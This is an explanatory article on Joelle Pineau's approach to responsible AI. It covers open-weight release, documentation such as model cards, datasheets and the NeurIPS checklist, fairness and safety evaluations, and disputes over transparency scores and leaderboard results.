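# Joelle Pineau on responsible AI practice: transparency, model cards and evaluation

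## Pineau's career and her case for openness as a safeguard

Joelle Pineau is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at McGill University. Since August 2025 she has also been the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models and related software to businesses and governments. She led Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory until May 2025. She believes AI developers act more responsibly when they document their systems, test them for harms they can measure and let outsiders inspect the results. Her view is part of a wider field called responsible AI. Much of the work in this field is fairly routine, such as writing the documentation released with a model or checking whether its errors affect some people more than others.

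Pineau studied engineering at the University of Waterloo, where she worked on the sensors of a six-legged walking robot, and then robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. Her doctoral thesis was about planning under uncertainty, or how a machine should choose actions when it has incomplete information. In a 2024 podcast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research*, she recalled moving into machine learning at McGill, applying it to health care and building early dialogue systems, the forerunners of today's chatbots. She also belongs to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

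She joined Meta in 2017 and kept her professorship. In an early 2026 interview, Pioneers of AI's *The “ChatGPT moment” for agentic AI*, she said FAIR grew from about 100 people to about 600 in her time there. She told University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty* that the laboratory had shared more than 1,000 pieces of code, models and datasets, which others had downloaded over 2.7 billion times. Fortune (2025) called her the face of Meta's open approach when she announced her departure in April 2025. She said she had taken the work as far as she could, and that the changed political climate in the United States made her want to work on Canada's AI capacity. Hemmadi (2025) reported her new post at Cohere on 14 August in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*. She leads product strategy there and supervises the research arm, Cohere Labs.

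### Models, weights and open release

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers (usually billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are, for most purposes, the trained model.

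Pineau says chatbots are made in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict or imitate from an enormous amount of data. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training on those ratings makes the answers more useful. Fine-tuning can also mean any later training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to adapt a finished model to another language.

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, outsiders can do little more than send prompts and read replies, and the company can change or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private, fine-tune it, study its internal calculations or train away its safety behaviour. Pineau distinguishes this from open source as she knew it in academia, where researchers share everything others need to reproduce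 a result. Open-weight releases often include the code for running a model but leave out the training code and training data. Journalists and companies still call many of them "open source".

### The argument from scrutiny

Pineau was arguing for openness by May 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B with researchers under a non-commercial licence. Meta had built the 175-billion-parameter model as a counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. IET's *Meta opens access to its massive AI language model* quotes her belief that others' ability to scrutinise work "is an important part of research". Meta's researchers had already tested the model for hate speech, stereotypes and toxic text. An article in BINUS University's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) reports that she thought much more remained to be done, and wanted "community researchers" to do it instead of closed laboratories.

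Pineau explains her reasoning most fully in a 2024 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review. She first argues that developers who know the world will inspect their algorithms, data and evaluations set themselves higher standards for safety, privacy and scientific quality from the first day. This benefit, if real, comes before any outsider inspects the work.

Academics and start-ups also find flaws in released models and report them quickly. Pineau said Meta often opened its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, so it could learn of faults early and repair them before a product shipped. By 2026 she had added a point about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Discussing OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that had gone viral within days, she told Pioneers of AI that however much red teaming a company does in house, it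 discovers the creative abuses only once the system is in use at scale. She gave this as a reason for "open sourcing early and often".

She had put the first half of the argument more bluntly in *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*, an interview The Verge published on 30 October 2023. Openness, she said, "drives us not to release anything that isn't very safe". Meta had, however, restricted the use of its Llama 2 model, released that July. The licence required companies with more than 700 million users to seek separate terms and barred developers from using Llama to train other models. Those terms do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which is the usual standard. In The Verge's paraphrase, Pineau defended the limits as a necessary balance between the benefits of sharing and the potential costs to Meta's business. The Verge later corrected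 its article to say that Meta, not FAIR, had released Llama 2, so she was defending a company decision and not only speaking for her own laboratory.

Pineau argues from experience that expected scrutiny makes developers careful, but in these interviews she cites no comparison between teams that publish and teams that do not. Meta's own Galactica, a language model for scientific knowledge, is an awkward case for her claim. The company released it with a public demo in November 2022. Users found that it produced fluent, plausible nonsense, and the demo lasted three days, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. The prospect of public scrutiny had not prevented the fault, but users found it quickly, which is consistent with the other half of her argument. A year later, Pineau said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that there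 were "a lot of good lessons learned" and that people were still asking her for the model.

### What outsiders need

Permission to inspect a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. OPT-175B shows the difficulty in plain arithmetic. At two bytes for each parameter, a common format, its weights fill 350 gigabytes, while the largest AI processors in general use in 2022 held 80. A laboratory therefore needed at least five of them just to load the model. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence said he would love to use it, but that few research laboratories had the infrastructure, a remark that *GPT-Free* reports. Access was a hurdle too. Meta (2022) counted more than 4,500 individuals and institutions that had asked for the model by late July, and 668 entities in 49 countries that had received it, about 300 of them universities. (These figures do not yield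 an acceptance rate, since many of the requests came from individuals.)

Pineau concedes much of this. She said in 2024 that universities struggle to get the processors and engineers that large models require. Hardware has since become less of an obstacle for some systems. She told Canadian legislators in 2026 that Cohere has models that run on two processors, while others need several dozen. That makes it easier for outsiders to run a finished model, but not to retrain it on different data to see whether a fault goes away.

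Outsiders lack the information to answer that kind of question. Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, praised Meta for publishing OPT's training notes and logbooks and thought they might be more useful than the model, according to UC Irvine's *ICS News Archive*. He has a point, because a researcher with only the weights can establish that a model treats two groups differently but will have a hard time tracing the difference to a particular source of data or a choice made during training. Outsiders are in roughly that position with the open-weight releases Pineau describes, which come without training code or data.

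Outsiders' findings also have to reach the developer. In Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16* (2024), Pineau said that outside teams had built about 19,000 models on top of Llama 2. She admitted that Meta lacked the capacity to follow them all, and that its way of choosing what to bring into the next Llama was "a little bit ad hoc". She hoped to organise the process better, as Meta had done with PyTorch, its widely used machine-learning library. The number of models is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because someone who fine-tunes a model for a new language may never look for its faults. Pineau said that some outsiders did contribute safety work, including better ways to reduce risks. But she did not say how many faults they found and Meta fixed, which would be the best test of her case for openness.

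### Faults that surface after release

A company that hosts a model can fix a newly found fault for every user at once, but it can't fix copies of the weights on other people's machines. Meta switched off the Galactica demo, yet the model's code stayed available. Three months later, the company was more careful with the first Llama and made researchers fill in a form to get it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". Within about a week, someone had posted a download link to Llama's weights on 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*.

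Pineau's replies concern the decision to release, and she never held that a company should publish everything. She told The Verge that when her teams did not know what harm a piece of work might do, they gave it to a smaller group first. Sometimes caution prevented a release. She told University Affairs that Meta kept back a speech model that could imitate a person's voice from a single sample, because the risk of misuse was too high and no method such as watermarking existed at the time to authenticate synthetic voices. She also said in 2024 that opening the models in Meta's products would invite attacks.

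Even with these replies, a company must still decide whether to release a model on the strength of its own tests, and Pineau's case for early release rests on the limits of those tests. Trying the model on a small group first is a sensible way round the problem, though the Llama leak shows that a model shared with a few people can quickly become available to everyone. Her argument is strongest when the worst likely fault is something like biased or false output, because the harm is tolerable and outsiders learn something useful. It is much weaker for a model whose undiscovered abilities could do serious damage before anyone reports them.

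People disagree about how much weight that second case deserves. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked Pineau whether she shared Bengio's worries about loss of control over AI. She answered that her concerns were different, and that years of building and testing large models had led her to prefer an approach based on measurable risk, like those used in the car, nuclear and aviation industries. That comparison also offers an argument against releasing weights openly, because a car maker can recall a faulty car and a regulator can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

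### From public release to customer control

That exchange took place on 13 April 2026 before the House of Commons industry committee (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). Her emphasis had shifted from researchers who inspect a published model, her main subject at Meta, to clients and digital sovereignty, which she defined as technical guarantees of "control, auditability and secure operations". Cohere installs its models on the customer's own premises, so the customer's data never reaches Cohere. She asked for sector-by-sector regulation that is proportionate to risk and based on evidence and measurement, and said that proving compliance is often a greater burden for companies than complying. Michael Ma, a committee member, summarised her earlier submission to the federal AI task force as an argument that sovereignty is safety.

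The argument gained force in June, when the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had spent years planning for such a cut-off. Pineau made the same point in TIME's August profile, *Joëlle Pineau* (2026), saying that customers who rent a model through the cloud can lose it to a price rise, a dispute with a government or an outage, and that no one can build a resilient business on that. Gomez said in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* that Cohere can neither see the data passing through its installed models nor shut them off.

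Critics of open release worry that the developer cannot take the model back. Here that is the selling point, but the safety problem remains. If Cohere finds a dangerous fault in an installed model, it depends on its customers to apply the repair. Unlike the publisher of a freely downloadable model, it at least knows who those customers are.

Auditability for a customer is also different from public scrutiny. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can record what the model does and test it on real cases, which no university can do from outside. But the bank can also correct its own copy without telling anyone, and then other users of the model learn nothing. The seller also keeps some control. Pineau told Pioneers of AI that building its own models lets Cohere decide what data goes into them and how to evaluate them, but a customer who receives the finished model can decide neither.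 She did not tell the committee who would do the audits or what the auditors would be able to see.

Public release remains part of her work. She says she was drawn to Cohere partly by its record of sharing research and models, and TIME describes several of the company's most powerful models, including its largest, Command A+, as open source. Customers who download open weights get much of the independence she now emphasises, and researchers can examine the same weights.

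### What her employers gain

Both companies profit from the position she defends. When Llama 2 came out, the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall told Fortune (2023) that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. David Evan Harris, who once managed responsible-AI research at Meta, said in GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". Pineau acknowledged some of this in 2024, saying that openness helped her recruit and that sharing research did Meta little harm because its products were strong thanks to their users, not secrets about AI.

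The link to revenue is more direct at Cohere. The Logic reports that Ottawa awarded the company $240 million for computing capacity and committed to testing its products for the public service. Pineau told the committee that the government should become "the first and best customer of Canadian AI". Raquel Dancho, a Conservative member, asked why Cohere had used the public money with CoreWeave, an American company that built and runs its data centre in Canada. Pineau replied that no Canadian-owned company could have built the cluster at the time, and that Cohere uses it for research, not to serve clients. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a supplier of sovereign AI trained its models on foreign-owned infrastructure.

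This bears on how long a company will keep acting on her argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. In 2024 Pineau said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, strongly supported open release and that she did not expect it to stop soon. In April 2026, a year after she announced her departure, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta still planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and check that the models added no new level of safety risk.

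## Documenting models and data

Outsiders can check only what a developer has documented. Pineau was working on this problem several years before Meta released OPT-175B, starting with scientific papers in her own field.

### The reproducibility checklist

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), Pineau and five colleagues tested how far readers could trust published results in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to maximize reward. They ran TRPO, a standard training method, ten times on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's chance choices, such as its starting weights. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016 on a standard statistical test) that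 a reader who didn't know both groups used the same method would have concluded that one group used a better one.

The choice of software also mattered. With networks of the same size, three existing implementations of TRPO had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A researcher could therefore make a new method look good, perhaps unknowingly, by comparing it with a weak implementation of an old one. Henderson and colleagues also found that researchers not uncommonly reported only their best few runs or averaged fewer than five runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and cites their work in telling readers to run several seeds.

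Pineau's remedy was a checklist, which she brought to NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, in late 2018. The following year NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a paper to fill it in. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reproduces all 17 items. Three cover whether the paper describes its method clearly, analyses how much time, memory or data the method needs, and links to the code. Three cover theoretical claims and their proofs, and the rest cover experiments. Authors had to state, for example, whether they had explained which data they left out, which settings they tried and how they picked the best, how many runs they did, how much the results varied and what computers they used. They could answer "no" or "not applicable" to any item, so they had to disclose that information was missing but did not have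 to provide it.

The checklist was one of three measures that NeurIPS tried in 2019. The conference also asked researchers to share the code for accepted papers, but did not require it, and invited volunteers to reproduce published results. Code accompanied 74.4% of accepted papers by the final deadline, up from less than 50% the year before. Volunteers from 73 institutions took on 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports.

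The figures for the checklist itself are less impressive. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful in judging a paper. For 87% of papers, authors said they had clearly defined the measures they reported, yet for 36% they said that error bars did not apply to their results, which Pineau and colleagues found surprising. Self-reported answers were also hard to confirm. When authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in only 71.5% of cases, though some reviewers may have missed the code. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but this could be because careful researchers both write better papers and fill in forms more fully. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that any of the three measures improved the quality of papers.

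They also cite an earlier study by Edward Raff, which suggests that papers leave out much of the information needed to reproduce them. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, but the gap is very large.

NeurIPS has kept a checklist and widened it to cover research ethics and effects on society. According to the copy attached to *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI exercise coaching, the conference will reject any submission without the checklist. Answering "no" to a checklist question is still generally acceptable.

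### Model cards and datasheets

A checklist helps reviewers judge an experiment, but people who build on a released model need other information, such as what the developer meant it for and what went into it. In 2018, two groups of researchers, neither of which included Pineau, proposed standard documents for this information. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card.

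A datasheet is a long questionnaire about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it should and shouldn't be used for, how it will be distributed and who will maintain it. Several questions are about people who appear in the data, including whether they knew about the collection and consented to it.

A model card is shorter and lists the developer, version, model type and licence. It also describes the intended uses and users, uses the developer advises against, the choice of training and test data, and known limits. It may also report whether the model performs worse for some groups of people. The developer fills in both documents, as authors do with the NeurIPS checklist.

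### What Meta released with OPT-175B

When Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, it also published a model card, a datasheet, a training logbook and an account of the computing power used. Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, hoped the release would "help provide a model for transparency that others in AI can follow", according to Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice*. She did not write the documents, but Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) thank her in *OPT* among those who supported the project inside the company.

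In the model card, Meta offered OPT-175B for research, especially research into responsible AI, and ruled out production use and real-world deployment. It warned of bias, unsafe output, repetitive text and invented facts. The card refers readers to the paper for details, and there Zhang and colleagues report that the model was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. An outsider with the weights could rerun those tests, and anyone who read the card could see that a company using the model in a customer-service chatbot was ignoring Meta's advice.

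The datasheet lists five sources of training text: a collection of more than 10,000 unpublished books, a set of story-like web pages, news articles, Reddit conversations, and parts of the Pile, a large public collection that includes Wikipedia and patent documents. Together they came to 800 gigabytes, or about 180 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Meta did not distribute the finished dataset. The original collections were public, so a researcher could search them for a particular book or website, but could not confirm that Meta had kept a given passage after filtering.

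Some of the datasheet's answers are poor. In one part, the team said that some of the data relates to people, such as news articles and Wikipedia descriptions. In the part on collection, they answered "No" to the same question and marked the questions about notice and consent as not applicable. Another question asks whether anything about the data might lead to unfair treatment of some groups. The team replied that their method "paves a way for building a scalable infrastructure for mining datasets", which does not answer it. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the model may have learned discriminatory associations from Reddit. A reader who relied on the datasheet alone would have missed a problem the team knew about, although publication let anyone who compared the two passages see the contradiction.

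The logbook is the most unusual of the four documents. A typical paper describes a training run as if it had gone to plan, but Meta released its staff's daily notes. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, so the team went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Outsiders could use the notes to see which decisions were improvised and the published code to retry some of them on a smaller model, though almost no one could have repeated the full run.

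Readers could check how much computing OPT-175B required with some arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With 175 billion parameters and a training schedule of about 300 billion tokens, the model needed around 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Meta used 992 processors and reported a top speed of 147 trillion operations a second on each. At that speed, training would take at least 25 days without interruption. The two months of failures recorded in the logbook give some idea of how much this estimate leaves out.

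Zhang and colleagues estimated carbon emissions of 75 tons for OPT-175B, about a seventh of an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. In a footnote, they add that trial runs, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled their total. They also note that developers have no standard way of counting emissions, so the one-seventh figure is best read as a rough comparison.

Meta made these documents public but restricted access to the largest model. It released the smaller versions, which ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and offered the largest model's weights on request to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Anyone Meta turned down could study the smaller versions but could not directly test the claims about the largest one.

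Zhang and colleagues wrote that, despite their datasheet and model card, the training data deserved more scrutiny, and that the technology was not ready for commercial use.

### System cards

A model card describes one model, but products often combine several. In February 2022, three months before OPT-175B, Meta's Responsible AI team published a prototype system card for the Instagram feed, which ranks posts from accounts a person follows. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) uses the example of an image classifier to explain why system cards are needed. The same classifier might help one system remove harmful posts and another recommend holiday photographs. Its model card would be identical in both cases, although a mistake would have quite different consequences in each.

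*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of system cards. A system card gives an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data, including protected information. Pineau is not a co-author of the paper.

Meta wanted both experts and ordinary users to understand the card, and it acknowledged several difficulties. The feed changes constantly, so a card goes out of date. Simplifying a technical explanation can make it wrong, and too much detail could help attackers. Outsiders can test less of what a system card says than they could with OPT's documents. They can't run the Instagram feed, so they have to take Meta's description largely on trust.

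### The "list of ingredients"

In September 2024 Pineau suggested that legislation could require developers to document the information they used to build a model, its capabilities and perhaps some results of their risk assessments (CP24, *AI companies could be more transparent to help users make informed choices*). Many companies already did this work, she said, but kept it to themselves. She compared the documentation to the list of ingredients on food, which lets shoppers decide for themselves whether to eat a product, though she did not yet have "a very prescriptive point of view" on what it should contain. She thought AI policy had been too "paternalistic", with others deciding what everyone should be allowed to do.

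For Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. The score doesn't measure whether the company's model is safe. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the latest edition when Pineau made her proposal, assessed 14 developers. It gave Meta's Llama 2 a score of 60, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 at 51, OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 47. The highest score was 85.

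Meta scored 31 points for Llama 4 in the index's most recent edition, from December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

| Edition | Average score | Meta | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 (Llama 2) | Near the average (Command) |
| May 2024 | 58 | 60 (Llama 2) | Declined to take part |
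| December 2025 | 41 | 31 (Llama 4) | Declined to take part |

Part of Meta's 29-point fall comes from a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the old questions unchanged and added 55 new ones, so the fall does not measure what Meta stopped disclosing. But Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and lost six points or fewer. Meta also submitted its own report, so its score did not suffer from a failure to take part. Pineau was leaving the company at the time.

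Cohere's only score dates from 2023, two years before Pineau joined. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave its Command model 60% for disclosing capabilities, 20% for data and nothing for training methods or the people who label data. The company declined to take part in 2024 and again in 2025, when the researchers approached it in April, four months before her appointment. One company that refused in 2025, which Wan and colleagues do not name, argued that this kind of transparency does not suit a business that sells to other businesses. The argument is weak, because the three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

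A different set of questions can produce a different ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the European Union's AI Act. Two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta each got 31 out of 42 points and tied for third place. The Stanford questions are much broader, covering matters such as energy use, government contracts and whistleblower protection. A law requiring a "list of ingredients" could therefore be demanding or easy to satisfy, depending on choices Pineau left open.

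### How far the food label works

The most obvious difficulty is documenting the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold this information, and some have legal ones, because authors and publishers want to know whether developers trained on their work.

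A buyer would learn less from even a full list of a model's data sources than from a food label. Someone with a peanut allergy knows what peanuts will do, but the OPT team, who knew every source they had used and had access to the model, could still only "suspect" that Reddit had made it more prone to toxic text. A buyer needs test results to find out how the model behaves. A list of sources is more useful to copyright holders and people worried about their private information, who want to know whether something is in the data.

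The Government of Canada's 2026 consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, raised several of these problems. It found that developers rarely disclose their training data in detail and have no widely adopted standard for recording where it came from. Many leading developers publish model or system cards, but these are hard to compare because they vary in content and follow no common format. Some observers the government cites doubt that one template could suit every kind of AI system. Most of the information comes from the developer, with little outside checking, and the cards have become so long and technical that the public may struggle to assess them.

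People may not act on a published warning. Meta put a warning about invented facts in OPT's model card in 2022. The consultation paper cites 132 Canadian legal decisions, issued between January 2024 and March 2026, in which someone had relied on a court case that did not exist. In 96 of them, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had generated the case.

Some of this criticism does not apply to Pineau's proposal, because she did not expect the average person to study the list. She said it would be useful to governments, companies and start-ups that adopt AI and have to answer for how they use it. A bank can employ someone to read a long model card, but it still needs to compare suppliers and to know whether anyone independent has checked their claims.

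Lawmakers elsewhere have already made parts of her list compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. They must also tell companies that build on these models what the models can and cannot do. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on the kinds of output their models produce, the intended uses and any restrictions. The largest of these developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

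Together, the two sets of rules cover all three of Pineau's ingredients. The EU template provides the missing common format, at least for training data, but a summary will not let a researcher search for a particular document, as the public sources of OPT's data did. California's rule on outside evaluators lets a buyer see how much of a risk assessment rests only on the developer's own claims.

Canada has no equivalent requirement. In a voluntary code launched in 2023, the government asks developers to publish their systems' capabilities and limitations. It is now developing a certification programme for trustworthy AI and spending $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Either could lead to more independent checking. The government has also promised further work on transparency but has not decided whether that will include a law.

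## Testing for bias and harm before release

A model card can list only the faults that someone has looked for. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, Pineau and six co-authors examined faults in chatbots in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha et al., 2017). The paper covers bias, inputs that confuse a model, leaks of private data, safety, systems that keep learning from their users, and research that others can't reproduce, with small experiments on the first three.

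### Early tests on chatbots

To test for bias, Pineau and her colleagues ran automatic detectors over four collections of conversations that researchers used to train chatbots. The hate speech detector labelled 0.63% of the Twitter collection as hate speech and 3.63% as offensive. For political discussions on Reddit, the figures were 2.38% and 4.50%. In a collection of technical support chats, the detector mistook "killing a process", an ordinary phrase for stopping a program, for hate speech, and the team had to correct the count.

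They then trained two chatbots on the Twitter data. When one of them picked words at random in proportion to their probability, 4.06% of its replies were offensive, slightly above the rate in its training data. When it searched for the most probable reply instead, the rate was 0.21%. A company that tested the chatbot using the search but released it using random selection would have underestimated the rate of offensive replies about twentyfold.

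The team also tested a way to reduce gender bias. Other researchers had adjusted word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, to weaken their links with gender. Henderson and colleagues trained one language model with the original vectors and one with the adjusted ones, then had each continue sentences that began with stereotypically male or female jobs. After "the evangelist", the male share of gendered words fell from about 83% to 71%. Across all the stereotypically male jobs, it fell only from 75.5% to 74.4%, so anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the method worked.

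To test privacy, the team hid ten made-up secrets among 10,000 exchanges and trained a model on them. When given the phrase that came before a secret, the model repeated the secret almost every time, provided the phrase was unlike the rest of the data. The model and dataset were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot leaks secrets. A third experiment showed that a typo could reverse a chatbot's answer. One chatbot agreed when told that the film "Inside Out" was really funny, but when the team left the second "i" out of "Inside", it replied that it had not found the film funny.

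Henderson and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully guarantee a chatbot's safety. They suggested guaranteeing only an upper limit on how often it gives replies that a separate model would classify as unsafe. Such a limit is only as reliable as that model, and theirs had trouble with the phrase "killing a process", which in computing means stopping a program.

### How a fairness evaluation works

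Pineau had encountered uneven performance as a student. She told Pioneers of AI about a work placement at a flight research laboratory in Ottawa, where pilots tested a speech recognition system in a helicopter. She asked whether it worked for women. The laboratory couldn't find a woman pilot, so her manager put her in the second seat to run the test. She said one person was enough for a sanity check but not for a thorough evaluation.

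Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) built *FACET*, a set of 32,000 photographs for testing computer vision models. The photographs show about 50,000 people, enough to compare groups. The team worked at FAIR, but Pineau is not one of the eight authors.

Trained reviewers in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan labelled the photographs. They drew a box around each person and chose from 52 occupations and activities, such as nurse, gardener or guitarist. They also recorded the person's apparent age group, gender presentation, skin tone and hair type. Skin tone is hard to judge because it looks different under different lighting, and a reviewer's own skin tone can affect the answer. Three reviewers therefore judged each person's skin tone, and each picked at least two neighbouring shades on a ten-shade scale.

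The main measure is recall, the share of real cases that a model finds:

recall = cases the model found ÷ all real cases

disparity = recall for group 1 − recall for group 2

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of nurses who look stereotypically female and 100 of nurses who look stereotypically male. A model labels 80 of the first group and 67 of the second as nurses. Its recall is 80% for one group and 67% for the other, a disparity of 13 percentage points in favour of the first. A disparity of zero means that the model does equally well on both, and a negative one favours the second group. (The FACET paper at one point puts the dividing line at 1, which would suit a ratio but not a subtraction.)

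The numbers of photographs are invented, but the gap is close to a real one. The team tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and its recall for nurses was 12.9 points higher for people who looked stereotypically female. Recall was also higher for this group among dancers (by 21.7 points) and reporters (16.0). It was higher for people who looked stereotypically male among gardeners (16.4) and craftsmen (13.6).

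The team also tested Faster R-CNN, a model that draws boxes around people. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the reviewer's box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| People in the photographs | Recall at 50% overlap | Recall at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin tone | 98.4 | 85.0 |
| Darkest skin tone | 96.5 | 80.4 |
| Dreadlocks, three lightest tones | 97.9 | 94.8 |
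| Dreadlocks, three darkest tones | 98.1 | 85.7 |

The model found nearly everyone under the looser standard, but under the stricter one it did noticeably worse on people with the darkest skin because its boxes fitted them less well. Among people with dreadlocks, the looser standard shows no disadvantage for darker skin, while the stricter one shows a gap of nine points. A developer who reported only the looser standard's results could truthfully say there was almost no problem.

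### What averages and labels hide

Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out when averaged. CLIP's gaps for gardeners and reporters average to 0.2 points, although the model is quite uneven on both. Overall scores mostly reflect results for people who look stereotypically male, because they make up two-thirds of the people in FACET.

Recall ignores false alarms, too. A model that labeled every woman in hospital scrubs a nurse would have perfect recall for female nurses, and its errors on female doctors would show up only in the figures for doctors.

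The labels record how people looked to reviewers, which may differ from how those people would describe themselves. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their categories risk erasing people who don't fit. Reviewers placed only 95 people outside the two main gender categories, so a single person can move that group's recall by more than a percentage point. The test may therefore be least reliable for the group most likely to be harmed by a model's assumptions.

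Even a reliable gap doesn't settle whether to release a model, because someone still has to decide how large a gap is too large.

### Models that Meta held back

In 2024, FAIR released Chameleon, a model that handles text and images together. Chameleon could generate images, but Meta removed that ability from the public version after a risk analysis. "We felt the safety measures are not mature enough," Pineau said in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*.

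She did not say what the analysis had found or what standard the safety measures had missed. Meta's technical paper on Chameleon reported safety tests in which reviewers judged fewer than 1% of responses to provocative crowdsourced prompts unsafe. This low rate makes the decision look cautious, but it doesn't explain what worried the company about images in particular.

The second appears to be the voice-imitating model she also described to University Affairs. By then FAIR was working on AudioSeal, a method of hiding a detectable mark in generated speech, and had given it to a small group of academics to examine. She didn't think it was ready to support a release.

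She did not name the voice model. It may be the one in *Voicebox* (2023), which thanks her for supporting the project. Meta published that research without releasing the model, and said it had built a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. If she meant this model, she presumably thought a laboratory classifier was not enough to protect the public, which is reasonable.

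A company that gives up publicity and outside contributions in this way probably takes the risk seriously. But without seeing the risk analyses, outsiders can't tell whether Meta applied a consistent standard or would make the same choice about a model it needed more.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

A developer that publishes its results can still choose the flattering ones. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of the models, Maverick, near the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download.

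The Verge reported that LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta's reading of its rules did not match what it expected from developers and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of custom versions. Meta's announcement had called the model experimental, but a reader could easily miss that. Pineau had told Computer Weekly the year before that Meta's generative AI team, not FAIR, developed Llama 2 and 3. She had already announced her departure when Llama 4 came out.

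Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. Researchers at Cohere's laboratory led the study four months before Pineau joined the company, with co-authors at several universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. LMArena let some developers test many unreleased models privately and publish only the score they liked. The team counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

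The Arena turns votes into ratings. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win a vote with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it partly reflects luck. A developer that tests many versions and publishes the highest rating is partly selecting for luck, and that rating will on average be higher than a typical one.

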